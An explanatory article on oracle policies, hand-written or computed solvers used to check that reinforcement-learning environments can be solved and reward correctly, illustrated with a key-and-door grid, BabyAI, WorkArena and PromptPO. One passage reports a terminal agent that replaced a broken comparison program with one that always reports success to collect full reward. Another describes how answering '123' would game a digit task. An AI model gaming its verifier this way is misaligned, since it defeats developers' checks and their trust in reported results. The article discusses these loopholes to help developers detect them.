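# Oracle policies: checking that a reinforcement-learning environment can be solved and rewards consistently before training

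## What an oracle policy is and what running one can show

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. An oracle policy is a program that does the same tasks without learning. Its author writes or computes it using knowledge of the task and expects it to earn full reward. Developers run the oracle before training to check whether the tasks can be solved and whether the solution earns the reward.

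### The basic terms and a small example

The environment is the program the agent acts in, such as a maze, a simulated robot arm, a copy of a shopping site, or a computer terminal. Its state at any moment is everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns another observation and a reward, which is a single number. The notation p(s′, r | s, a) means the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. A policy is the rule that chooses the next action from what the agent has observed so far, and training is a search for a better policy.

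An episode is one run from start to finish. Gymnasium, an open-source library, gives many environments the same interface for running episodes. According to the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, a call to `reset` starts an episode, and each call to `step` submits one action and returns its consequences. A random seed or a configuration file usually fixes the starting situation, and each specific starting situation is a task instance.

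Most environments also have a time limit, set as a maximum number of actions. Gymnasium reports an episode as "terminated" when the state meets a condition defined by the task, such as reaching a goal, and as "truncated" when time runs out. Learning algorithms need to distinguish the two because there is no future reward to estimate after termination, but there may be after truncation. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that a large number of implementations had treated them alike.

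The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Many algorithms use a discounted return, which gives later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward for action k by γᵏ⁻¹, where γ is slightly below 1. Here, "return" means the undiscounted sum unless a discount appears.

In a small example grid, a wall with a locked door separates the agent from a goal. The agent earns a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key, 0.2 for opening the door, and 0.7 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The time limit is 30 actions. An oracle for one instance of this grid does the following.

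| Action | What happens | Reward | Return so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The agent walks to the key | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | It picks up the key | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5–7 | It walks to the door | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | It opens the door | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 9–11 | It walks through the doorway towards the goal | 0 | 0.3 |
| 12 | It reaches the goal and the episode ends | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The return is 1.0, with 18 actions to spare. With γ = 0.99, the same run would return about 0.91 and a slower run would return less, so the undiscounted sum is easier to check against. The check should also cover how the episode ends. If the oracle collected 1.0 but the episode continued to action 30, reaching the goal would give the reward without ending the episode, which is a defect even though the return is correct.

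*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) includes a well-known program of this sort for a richer version of the same world, a gridworld with keys, locked doors and written instructions. The program is a bot, hand-crafted using knowledge of the tasks, that can produce successful demonstrations for all 19 levels. It receives each instruction already parsed, which the learning agent does not. Information available to the oracle but not to the agent is called privileged information. The bot limits its use of such information by tracking which cells have come into view and relying only on what an explorer could have seen. BabyAI used the bot in place of a human teacher, but a program like this can also test the levels.

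### Two other meanings of "oracle"

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the system under test, and traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. Formally, it is a function that takes a sequence of inputs and responses and returns true or false. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*. Their oracle measures how far an agent's behaviour complies with the reward function during training and labels the training program "Buggy" if the trend is wrong, but takes no actions in the environment itself.

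Every environment with a reward has a verifier, the code that inspects an outcome and computes the reward. The verifier is close to a test oracle, whereas an oracle policy produces the behaviour that the verifier scores. The two are easy to confuse in work on language-model agents, where "oracle" may mean a reference solution in one paper and the program that answers are compared with in another.

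Learning theorists use "oracle" in yet another sense, for an idealised subroutine that an algorithm may call. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) defines an algorithm as oracle-efficient if it is computationally efficient and provably correct when given query access to the oracle. One example in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) is a subroutine that computes a worst-case value estimate for any given policy. Theorists can assume such a subroutine exists, whereas an oracle policy must be implemented and run.

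### Probe environments

A probe environment tests the learning algorithm, whereas an oracle policy tests the environment. The probe is so simple that its author knows exactly what a working algorithm must learn in it, so a failure points to the algorithm. *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for the AgileRL training library, describes a series of increasingly complex probes. In the simplest, the agent sees only one observation, whose value is 1. If the agent does not learn that number, something is wrong with the value network's loss. Later probes make the reward depend on the observation, then add discounting, then make the reward depend on the agent's action, and each addition tests another component of the algorithm.

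Running an oracle tests the environment with a policy that is already trusted. A project needs to check both the environment and the learning algorithm, because an agent that scores zero may have a broken algorithm or an impossible task, and its learning curve looks the same in either case.

AgileRL's probes for language models include a small oracle run. One of these environments shows a digit d, and the right answer is the remainder of d divided by 3, plus 1. Before training, a few lines of code read the right answer from the environment's diagnostic output, submit it and print the reward, which should be +1.

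### What a pass and a failure establish

An instance is solvable if some policy, using the permitted actions within the time limit, reaches full reward. In symbols, with G(π, i) for the return of policy π on instance i and G_full for full reward, instance i is solvable when

∃π : G(π, i) = G_full.

This claims only that such a policy exists, so one example is enough to prove it. For the key-and-door grid, that example is the oracle's twelve actions, which anyone can replay to check. Gymnasium's automatic checker tests whether observations fit their declared format and whether runs with the same seed give the same results. AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators* points out that such checks do not prove that an environment can be solved or that its rewards are valid.

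A successful run proves only that one instance can be solved, and the next seed may put the key on the far side of the locked door. If the environment is also random during the episode, the proof covers only the random outcomes that occurred in that run. The oracle may also use information the agent doesn't have. If it reads the key's coordinates from the program's memory, its success shows that a winning sequence of actions exists, but not whether an agent that has to search for the key can finish within 30 actions.

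A failed run proves much less than a successful one, because an instance is unsolvable only if every policy fails, and the oracle is a single policy that may contain mistakes. Suppose it finishes the grid with a return of 0.3. It has received the rewards for the key and the door but not the 0.7 for the goal, so the problem occurs after action 8. Perhaps a second wall blocks the way to the goal, or the code that gives the final reward never runs. Or perhaps the oracle's route planner still marks the doorway as a wall, and the environment is fine. The partial return helps the developer locate the problem, but it doesn't show whether the environment or the oracle caused it. Until the developer has ruled out errors in the oracle, the verdict on the instance is "unknown".

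A second asymmetry is between completeness and soundness. In software testing, Barr and colleagues call a test oracle complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. Here, the verifier is the test oracle. An oracle policy gives it one example of correct behaviour, so a pass is a single observation in favour of completeness. It is no evidence of soundness, because the verifier has not been given any incorrect behaviour to reject.

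Suppose, for instance, that a bug leaves the grid's door unlocked. An agent could then skip the key and still collect 0.9. The oracle always arrives with the key in hand, so it scores 1.0 with the bug or without it. AgileRL's digit task has a similar gap by design. The reward is positive if the right digit appears anywhere in the model's text, and the right digit is always 1, 2 or 3, so the answer "123" wins every time. No number of runs with the correct digit would bring that to light. (AgileRL does mention that some of its scripts measure exact matches, which is stricter than the reward.)

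Finding shortcuts of this kind requires policies that misbehave on purpose. At a minimum, developers should run the oracle alongside a control policy whose correct score they know in advance, such as one that does nothing and should earn no reward. AI Engineer recommends pairing a reference solution with an unchanged starting state or a deliberately invalid solution. If both pass or both fail, developers should check the task's set-up and verifier before adjusting the agent.

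### The cost of finding out after training

Suppose a trained agent averages 0.86 on the key-and-door grid. It may have more to learn, but a perfect agent would also average 0.86 if the environment had either of two faults. In the first, the key is behind the locked door in 14 of every 100 instances, so a perfect agent scores 0 on those and 1.0 on the rest. In the second, every instance is sound but the reward for reaching the goal fails to register in one episode out of five, so a perfect agent averages 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. A developer who sees only the average will probably blame the agent and train it for longer. The inconsistent reward also harms training, because a fifth of the agent's successes give the algorithm evidence that the right behaviour was a poor one.

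Real environments can be far worse than this. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied 500 websites generated by language models to train web agents. The raw sites averaged 12.4 defects each, including broken links, missing buttons and records that contradicted one another across pages. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. An agent that completes 45% of such a set looks mediocre, even though it has completed more than nine in ten of the feasible tasks. Automated checking and repair raised the feasible share to 94.8%, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better. Before the repair loop stops, Zhang and colleagues require a bounded sequence of actions that completes each task, which is the same kind of proof that an oracle run provides.

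A bad reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to reproduce the behaviour of a program that compares software version numbers. The supplied program was broken and reported success for every comparison, and the verifier scored answers by their agreement with it. The agent noticed, wrote a replacement that always reports success, and received full reward. An oracle that compared version numbers correctly would have disagreed with the broken program on any test containing a false comparison, and its lower score would have given someone a reason to inspect the task.

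How much work is wasted when a fault is found late depends on where the fault was. AI Engineer notes that if only the final marking was wrong and the complete outcomes survive, developers can mark the old attempts again. A fault in the training reward requires a new training run, because the old reward has already shaped the policy. Some developers therefore require the oracle to succeed before they use an environment for training. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a method for generating command-line tasks, admits an environment to the training pool only if its oracle solution earns a reward of 1 under the generated tests. However, the same model writes the instruction, solution and tests together, so a misunderstanding common to all three would still pass this check.

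## Writing a policy that completes the task

The simplest oracle is a fixed list of actions worked out in advance. For the key-and-door grid, the list would hold the twelve actions shown earlier, and a loop would submit them one at a time. Such a list takes minutes to write and anyone can replay it, but it fails if the key starts in a different cell because the actions don't depend on what the environment returns.

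A program that generates tasks can avoid this problem by writing a new list for each one. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) studies agents that handle requests such as cancelling an event or replying to an email. Each of its generators returns a task along with an optimal plan and a naive one. On the test tasks, the optimal plans average 2.11 tool calls, compared with 4.52 for the naive plans.

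Even then, literal values can fail. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect constraints such as rate limits and expiring tokens, and its seed changes the order of the resources, the content of the tokens and the timing. An oracle that replayed a token from one seed would present the wrong token on the next. It has to copy the token from the response it has just received, so it can't be a fixed list of actions. All 33 of the benchmark's oracles pass on all ten seeds.

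### State machines and planners

A state machine chooses each action by testing conditions. For a robot arm, the rules might be to move above the peg if the gripper is elsewhere, to descend and close if it is above the peg, and to carry the peg to the target once it has a grip. Because the program tests the conditions at every step, it can recover from a small slip that would make a fixed list of actions fail. The hard part is choosing the thresholds. If the test for "above the peg" is too loose, the gripper misses the peg, and if it is too strict, the arm hovers until time runs out.

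Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, comes with rule-based policies. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) measured them over 100 episodes with the objects and goals in random positions. With a limit of 150 steps, 42 tasks had success rates above 90%, but Disassemble reached only 50%. With 200 steps, every task passed 90%, and Disassemble rose to 91%. Most of its failures therefore seem to have come from the time limit. The remaining 9% of episodes could have failed because of impossible starting positions or clumsy control, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

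A path planner computes a route from a model of the environment. On a grid, the usual method is breadth-first search, which visits every cell one step from the agent, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. The first route it finds is therefore a shortest one. *VeriWorld* (2026), a benchmark for spatial reasoning in 3D environments, uses this search where the task is only to reach a cell. The program returns a path if the goal is reachable and `None` otherwise, but the benchmark has no check that an agent can finish within the step budget.

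Planning costs more as the model has to include more. A search over cells alone fails on the key-and-door grid, because the locked door blocks every route to the goal. The planner would have to search over combinations of the agent's cell, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. In an 8-by-8 grid that makes 64 × 2 × 2 = 256 states, which is trivial. With ten keys and ten doors it makes 64 × 2²⁰, or about 67 million. It is usually easier for the author to fix the order of the subgoals and leave only the walking to the planner, as in this oracle for the grid:

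```
next_action(s):
    if the agent does not hold the key:
        target, final = s.key,  PICK_UP
    else if the door is not open:
        target, final = s.door, OPEN
    else:
        target, final = s.goal, MOVE

    path = shortest_path(from s.agent to target,
                         not crossing walls or a closed door)
    if there is no path:
        stop and report "no route to", target
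    if target is the next cell:
        return final, in the direction of target
    return MOVE, in the direction of the next cell on path

run(env, seed):
    env.reset(seed)
    total = 0;  terminated = false;  n = 0
    while not terminated and n < 30:
        action = next_action(env.state)
        reward, terminated = env.step(action)
        total = total + reward;  n = n + 1
        print n, action, reward, total
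    return total, terminated, n
```

The run passes if `total` is 1.0, allowing for rounding, and `terminated` is true. If the key is behind the locked door, the program stops with "no route to key", which is more useful than a score of 0. `next_action` works from any position, so the policy can still complete the task if the environment occasionally ignores a move.

### The BabyAI bot

The grid task above always requires the same subgoals in the same order. BabyAI's levels include mazes of several rooms, with objects in the way and instructions in several parts, so its bot has to work out the order as it goes. The bot has six subgoals: go next to an object or cell, open, close, pick up, drop, and explore.

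The bot keeps its subgoals on a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items only at the top, and always works on the top one. If that subgoal needs something else first, the bot puts the prerequisite on top of it. When the prerequisite is complete, the bot removes it and resumes the subgoal underneath. Suppose the instruction is to go to a red ball, which lies out of sight behind a locked door. In simplified form, the stack changes like this:

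| Situation | Stack, with the current subgoal first |
|---|---|
| The episode starts | go to ball |
| The bot has not seen a red ball | explore → go to ball |
| The only way onward is a locked door, and the key is in view | go to key → pick up → go to door → open → explore → go to ball |
| The door is open | explore → go to ball |
| The ball comes into view | go to ball |

If the key were also out of sight, the bot would put another "explore" on top of "go to key". The same mechanism handles a box that blocks a corridor. The bot doesn't need a separate rule for "find the key to the door that hides the ball", because the general rules produce that behaviour when the layout requires it.

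The bot uses a shortest-path search to reach objects, to find the closest door and, while exploring, to find the closest cell that it hasn't yet seen.

The bot uses only cells it has already seen, so it is slower and its code is longer, but its action count includes the actions needed for searching. If it finishes within the time limit, its run is an example of how an agent that also has to search can do so.

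A bot like this needs maintenance as its environment changes. Farama Foundation's *BabyAI GoTo* describes demonstration data generated by the bot after it was adapted to the latest version of the environment. The datasets have "optimal" in their names, but a bot that has to choose where to look first will sometimes choose badly. Proving that a score is the maximum takes a separate argument.

### WorkArena's browser scripts

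For a web task, the oracle is often a script that operates the site through a browser. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) includes handwritten scripts for 33 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage office and IT work. The tasks include filling in forms, filtering lists and ordering equipment, and they yield 19,912 instances. The scripts use Playwright, a library that controls a real browser.

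This is laborious because the forms have up to 26 fields, some behind tabs, and the value in one field can make another required. Some text boxes suggest completions as the user types, so the script has to handle the suggestions as well as the text. Pages also contain other pages, which makes elements harder to locate.

BrowserGym, the software that connects agents to these tasks, defines each task with four functions. `setup` creates any database records the task needs and opens the starting page. `validate` checks the outcome and returns the reward, and `teardown` removes whatever the task created. The fourth function, `cheat`, is the oracle and is optional.

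According to Drouin and colleagues, the oracles ensure that each task is feasible, act as ground truth for agents that learn, and make it easier to find and adjust tasks after an update to ServiceNow. Moving one button can break a browser script. This is the main weakness of such scripts, but it is useful here because a maintainer who runs them all after an update gets a list of tasks to inspect and doesn't have to infer the problem from a drop in agents' scores.

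Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) extended the WorkArena benchmark with 682 longer tasks in *WorkArena++*. In one, an IT worker sets up a new employee by creating a user account, ordering a laptop and assigning it to that user. Every task has an oracle and a verifier, which they call a validator. The validator inspects the database and the current page and returns 0 or 1. They made both by chaining together the oracles and validators of simpler tasks.

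Chaining simple oracles into workflows saves a lot of writing. It also tests whether the steps work together, because a script can't assign a laptop to a user if an earlier step failed to create the user's account. But a mistake in one simple oracle spreads to every workflow that contains it.

The oracles' action counts also help check whether the step limit is long enough. Boisvert and colleagues stop their agents after 50 steps, which they judge from these counts to be enough for most of the tasks. For the rest, an oracle's success doesn't show that an agent could finish within the limit.

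### Hidden state or the agent's observations

The key-and-door oracle reads `env.state`, so it knows the key's position even when the agent couldn't see it. This keeps the program short, which leaves fewer bugs that could be mistaken for faults in the environment. The BabyAI bot is instead limited to what the agent has seen, and comparing it with a later version without that limit shows how much the choice changes.

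*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test whether language models could plan, without also testing whether they could explore. Malek and colleagues therefore gave the models the position of every object and rebuilt the bot with the same information. Their OmniBot never explores, so it goes straight to a key that the original bot would first have had to find. It solves every instance in the benchmark, which excludes three levels that can generate impossible tasks. Its routes are near-optimal, although on rare instances a model found a shorter one. Full visibility was the right choice for this bot because the models had it too.

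An oracle that reads hidden state would be the wrong choice if the agent had to search. Suppose the key in the small grid is always in one of two alcoves, and looking in the wrong one takes 20 extra actions. An oracle that reads the key's position finishes in 12 actions either way. An agent that guesses wrong needs 32, which exceeds the limit of 30. Both instances are solvable by the definition, since for each one some policy goes to the correct alcove first. But no agent that relies on its observations can be sure of solving both, and running the oracle will not reveal this.

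For such environments it is worth writing both versions. Most of the code can stay the same: the author replaces `env.state` with a map built from the observations and adds a branch that explores when the key isn't on the map. If only the version with hidden state passes, the agent may be missing information or time. (The difference also matters when developers compare trained agents with the oracle's score.)

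Instructions can also be privileged information. The BabyAI bot works from parsed instructions, so its success is not evidence that the original wording is clear. In half of the WorkArena++ tasks, the agent gets its details from a ticket and may have to look up the procedure in a company knowledge base. A script that already contains the right values can complete the workflow even if the ticket omits one of them.

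### The agent's own actions

An oracle can also bypass the environment's actions. In the grid, one line of code could set the agent's position to the goal. On a website, a script could write the finished record straight into the database and then call the verifier. This checks that the verifier accepts a correct outcome, but it skips everything an agent would have to do to produce that outcome. Here are four possible faults in the grid, and whether each design would expose them:

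| Fault | Edits the state directly | Reads hidden state, uses the agent's actions | Uses only observations and the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward for reaching the goal never registers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The pick-up action has no effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| The time limit is 10 actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| The observation leaves out the key | No | No | Yes |

Editing the state directly is still useful for diagnosis. If a direct edit passes but the full oracle fails, the verifier is probably fine, and the developer should check the actions, the time limit and the oracle itself. If both fail, the developer should check the verifier first.

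WorkArena's scripts are somewhere in between. They click on the real page, so a broken submit button would stop them. However, ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym* runs them by calling `env.task.cheat(env.page, …)` and notes that agents must use `env.step()` instead. An agent typically clicks an element by giving an identifier that BrowserGym has attached to it. If BrowserGym failed to attach one to a button in a nested page, the script could still press the button, but the agent could not.

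The script also bypasses the agent's step limit. Drouin and colleagues allowed their agents 15 steps per episode, and acknowledged that some WorkArena tasks might need more unless the agent could submit several actions at once. BrowserGym can be set to accept arbitrary Python code as an action, including Playwright commands, so a developer could send the whole script through `env.step()`. That would test more of the environment, but not the identifiers or the number of ordinary steps the task takes.

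The agent's interface includes the clock and file permissions as well as the list of actions. ContractBench runs its oracles under the same virtual clock as the agents, which matters when a token can expire between two calls. *Permission Denied* (2026) runs coding agents under restrictive access rules and attributes a failure to the model only if at least one solution passes under those rules. The first candidate is the task's official reference solution.

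Some of those tasks needed repairs because they relied on a program path or working directory that belonged to the administrator account. The repaired verifier also accepts the required file in a workspace where the agent can write, and the same verifier runs at every level of restriction. Other tasks had no permitted solution. One required a file that could only be downloaded through a blocked website. An oracle with administrator rights and an open internet connection would have passed these tasks, but its success would not have shown whether the agent could complete them.

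At least one version of the oracle should therefore submit its actions through the same function as the agent, with the same permissions and clock. *Small agents should know what their tools do* does something similar when scoring. Its verifier replays the recorded tool calls on a fresh copy of the starting state, whether a script or a model made them.

### Who should write it

Suppose an agent's task is to reorder every item with fewer than 10 units in stock. The developer misremembers the rule as "10 or fewer" and writes both the oracle and the verifier that way. When an item has exactly 10 units, the oracle orders it and earns full reward, while an agent that follows the instruction correctly gets 0. Running the oracle again will never reveal the mistake, because the oracle and the verifier both use the wrong rule.

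A second person who wrote the oracle from the instruction alone would probably have written "fewer than 10", and the first instance with exactly 10 units would have failed. That failure might mean the verifier is wrong or the instruction is ambiguous, and both are worth learning before training. The second author shouldn't read the verifier first, because they would then resolve any ambiguity the way the verifier does. A developer who works alone can get a little of the same benefit by writing the oracle before the reward code, though this won't catch a misreading of the task.

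Automatic generation makes it more likely that a task's request, goal conditions and optimal plan share a mistake, because an error in the logic of a generator that produces all three can appear in each of them. The same can happen when one language model writes an entire task for Envs-FORGE. The plans are still good tests of the tools and the replay code, but they are weak evidence that the goal conditions match the request.

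One remedy is to have people check the task separately. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate scenarios in text environments, and oracle agents with complete knowledge of each environment to produce and replay solutions. Trained annotators also judged whether the instructions were clear and the tasks solvable. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the 2,100 candidate scenarios, 1,500 remained after the automated checks, the annotators' review and the replays.

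Boisvert and colleagues also had people do the tasks. Every WorkArena++ task already had an oracle, but the language models they tested scored close to zero, so the researchers wanted to know whether the tasks were solvable. Fifteen volunteers attempted a sample of 98 instances through a tool that matched the agents' interface. They succeeded on 93.9% of the instances, although most had little or no experience of ServiceNow and only half an hour of training.

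The volunteers tested what the scripts leave out, because they had to understand the instructions and find the information, and they had no part in writing the validators. Testing with people takes much more work than running a script, and it can't be repeated after every change to the code. It therefore makes sense to run the oracle on every task and have people who didn't write the tasks try a sample.

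### Policies written by language models

A language model could be the second author. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) studied PromptPO, a method in which a model writes policies as Python programs. The model, Gemini 3 Pro, received the reward function's code and a description of the states and actions, but no description of how actions change the state. In each round it wrote ten candidate policies. PromptPO ran them all and returned the best one, with its results, for the model to improve.

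PromptPO matched or beat the best standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, usually with far fewer interactions. On grids, its programs ran planning algorithms such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the return available from each state. For robots, they were proportional controllers, which push harder the further the robot is from its target. The controllers worked well in four Meta-World tasks, where an action moves the gripper by some distance, but did worse than reinforcement learning in most of the six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where an action sets the torque on each joint. Newer models may narrow that gap, but for now a hand-tuned or trained controller looks like a safer oracle for torque-controlled tasks.

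The figure of 15 includes ties in which both methods failed. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill built five random 10-by-10 grids called NoiseWorld, with cell types whose effects the model had to discover. For instance, some cells send the agent back to the start, and others end the episode with a penalty. On two of the grids, the goal pays its reward of 1,000 only if the agent has already visited two special cells in the right order. Neither PromptPO nor the learning algorithms discovered this rule. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill told the model the rule for one of these grids, NoiseWorld5, it wrote a near-optimal policy.

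This is encouraging for anyone who wants an oracle. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill withheld the rules to allow a comparison with learning from experience, but the developer of an environment can supply them. The result also shows that failed runs don't prove an environment is unsolvable, since two very different methods had failed on NoiseWorld5 even though the board could be solved.

A policy from PromptPO can serve as an oracle, at least where the actions are fairly coarse. If the policy earns full reward through the agent's own interface, the instance is solvable, no matter who wrote the policy. Full reward is much weaker evidence that the reward function is right, because PromptPO shows the model that function and asks for a policy that maximises it. In the stock example, the model would read "10 or fewer" in the code and order accordingly. For an independent check, the developer should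 give the model the instruction and the environment's rules but not the reward code.

An oracle may also rely on memorised details of the environment. In a maze task, PromptPO reproduced the publicly documented standard layout without internet access, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill had to draw a new maze. A memorised map would let an oracle succeed even if the observations lacked something the agent needed, but the oracle would fail on any other layout. The policy is ordinary Python, so the developer can read it before relying on its score, and should look in particular for coordinates and other constants that appear in neither the instruction nor the observations.

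## Establishing that the oracle's score is the maximum

An oracle's author may want to claim that it completes the task, that it earns the full reward the designer stated, or that no policy could earn more. On the key-and-door grid, reaching the goal proves the first claim, and a return of 1.0 proves the second. No number of successful runs can prove the third claim, that the oracle is optimal, because they test only one policy. The designer's figure doesn't prove it either, since the code may give more reward than the designer intended.

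When the reward is slightly more complicated, an oracle can complete the task without earning the maximum score. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.01 per action to encourage short routes. An oracle that takes 14 actions completes the task with a return of 0.86, but a 12-action route would return 0.88.

An oracle shows that a task can be solved by completing it within the time limit. The oracle also needs to be optimal if a developer uses it to measure an agent's optimality gap, the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own. If it isn't optimal, the measured gap may be too small, and a good agent may even score above the supposed maximum.

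### Adding up the payments

The cheapest proof comes from reading the reward code. The author lists every payment it can make, the most that each can pay (mⱼ) and the most times that each can occur in an episode (nⱼ). For any policy π,

G(π) ≤ Σⱼ nⱼ mⱼ.

For the original grid, without the per-action penalty, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.0. No policy can score more than this, and the oracle scored 1.0 in its run, so it is optimal. The bound can be computed without modeling how the grid works, and it holds for every seed.

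The sum is a valid upper bound only if the agent can collect each reward just once. If the agent could drop the key and collect another 0.1 for picking it up again, the sum would be too low. The author should therefore find the code that enforces each limit, such as a flag that records the first pick-up.

The bound can also be too high. If one key fits two chests, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.8, and breaks after one use, the sum is 1.3 but the maximum is 0.8. Penalties per action cause a similar problem, because the bound then depends on the fewest actions that could complete the task. Measuring distances as if the walls weren't there can give a safe minimum, since walls can only lengthen a route. If that minimum is 12 actions, the bound is 0.88 and a 12-action oracle is optimal. If it is 10, the bound is 0.90, and the oracle's score may be up to 0.02 below the maximum.

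### Backward induction

In an environment small enough to list every state, backward induction finds the maximum exactly. It starts at the end of the episode, where no reward remains, and works back one action at a time:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + E V_{t+1}(s′) ].

V_t(s) is the most reward that any policy can collect on average from state s onward, after t actions. The reward for action a is r(s, a), the next state is s′, and E is the average over random outcomes. V is 0 once time has run out or the episode has ended.

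In the correctly rewarded grid, the agent is four moves from the goal just after it opens the door. With the limit of 30 actions, the last few steps of the calculation look like this:

| State | V₃₀ | V₂₉ | V₂₈ | V₂₇ | V₂₆ | V₂₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, 1 move from the goal | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Door open, 2 moves from the goal | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
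| Door open, 3 moves from the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Door open, 4 moves from the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Holding the key beside the closed door | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

After 29 actions, only an agent next to the goal can still reach it. After 28, an agent two moves away can step closer, which earns no reward now but leads to a state with value 0.7. In the last row, the value rises once enough time remains to open the door and then walk to the goal, giving V₂₅ = 0.2 + V₂₆ = 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The same calculation at the starting position gives V₁₉ = 0.3 and V₁₈ = 1.0, because the whole route takes 12 actions. V₀ at the start is also 1.0, which equals the oracle's return.

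The state has to include everything that affects later rewards. If the agent can drop the key, two situations may look identical even though the pick-up reward is still available in only one of them, so the state needs an extra bit to record whether that reward is still available. The calculation should also call the environment's own step function, because a second copy of the rules might not contain the same bugs. If V₀ is then higher than the designer's figure, the code rewards something the designer didn't count.

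When the environment is random, V₀ is an average. Suppose the agent is next to the goal, each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 0.7. With one action left, the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With two left, it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.672. A single episode returns either 0.7 or 0, so the author has to compare the calculated value with the oracle's average over many episodes.

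The comparison should use returns from the starting state, not the share of actions that match the optimal policy. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) used a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in a small environment, to test neural-network policies written by language models. Two networks chose an optimal action in 39% of states, yet both had the optimal probability of success from the starting state because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

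### Planning over beliefs

Backward induction over states assumes that the policy can see the state. When it can't, the agent has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything observed so far. The same recursion works with a belief b in place of the state:

V_t(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) V_{t+1}(b′) ].

Here r(b, a) is the expected reward, o is a possible observation, and b′ is the belief after that observation.

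In the earlier grid, the key is in one of two alcoves, and looking in the wrong one adds 20 actions. An agent that guesses right gets a return of 1.0. One that guesses wrong picks up the key at action 24, opens the door at action 28 and runs out of time two moves from the goal, with a return of 0.3. If the alcoves are equally likely, an agent that relies on its observations can average at most 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. An oracle that reads the key's position averages 1.0, which is the maximum for a policy with that information.

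*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's shortfall against a full-state oracle into a learning gap and an information penalty. An agent that averages 0.60 in the alcove grid falls short by 0.40. Of that, 0.05 is the learning gap and 0.35 is the information penalty, which training cannot remove.

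An exact solution can still miss the maximum if it ignores the agent's belief about the hidden state. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding agent in a world with 46 reachable states and some hidden variables. The aim is to minimise the time per task. A table solved exactly over the observed state takes 29.94 minutes. A controller that tracks a belief using QMDP, an approximate method that plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, takes 27.9 minutes. A controller that knows the hidden state takes 18.82 minutes. If that controller is the best possible, the minimum for an agent with a memory lies between 18.82 and 27.9 minutes.

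In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built oracles for two games with hidden information, Mastermind and a maze. They trained language models to improve over three attempts at the same task, then tested them on these two games, which were not used in training.

In this version of Mastermind, the player has three guesses per episode to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possible codes. Each reply gives the number of correct digits in the right position and the number in the wrong position. The belief is the set of codes that fit every reply so far. The oracle tries every guess and every possible reply, so it finds the best policy for its objective.

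A player who cannot see the code can win the first episode at most 47.5% of the time, while an oracle that read the code would win every time. A first guess with three different digits divides the 120 codes by reply into groups of 36, 27, 18, 18, 9, 6, 3, 2 and 1. Within any group, the player can find at most nine codes with the two remaining guesses, because the second guess has at most nine possible replies and the player can try only one code after each. The total is therefore at most 5 × 9 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 57 of the 120 codes. A first guess that repeats a digit does no better.

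Lin and colleagues do not specify whether the Mastermind oracle plans each episode separately or all three together. This could matter because their training reward is the number of successes across all three episodes. A guess that lowers the chance of winning the current episode may be worthwhile if it reveals information that helps in later ones.

The maze oracle has a clearer mismatch. An agent sees only the four neighbouring cells, has nine moves per episode, and scores a success if it reaches the goal. The oracle plans on a map built from its observations, but it maximises a different reward: 100 for the goal, 1 for each new cell and −0.1 for returning to a known one. (The published description also awards 100 for hitting a wall, presumably because of a missing minus sign. A planner that followed it literally would keep walking into walls.)

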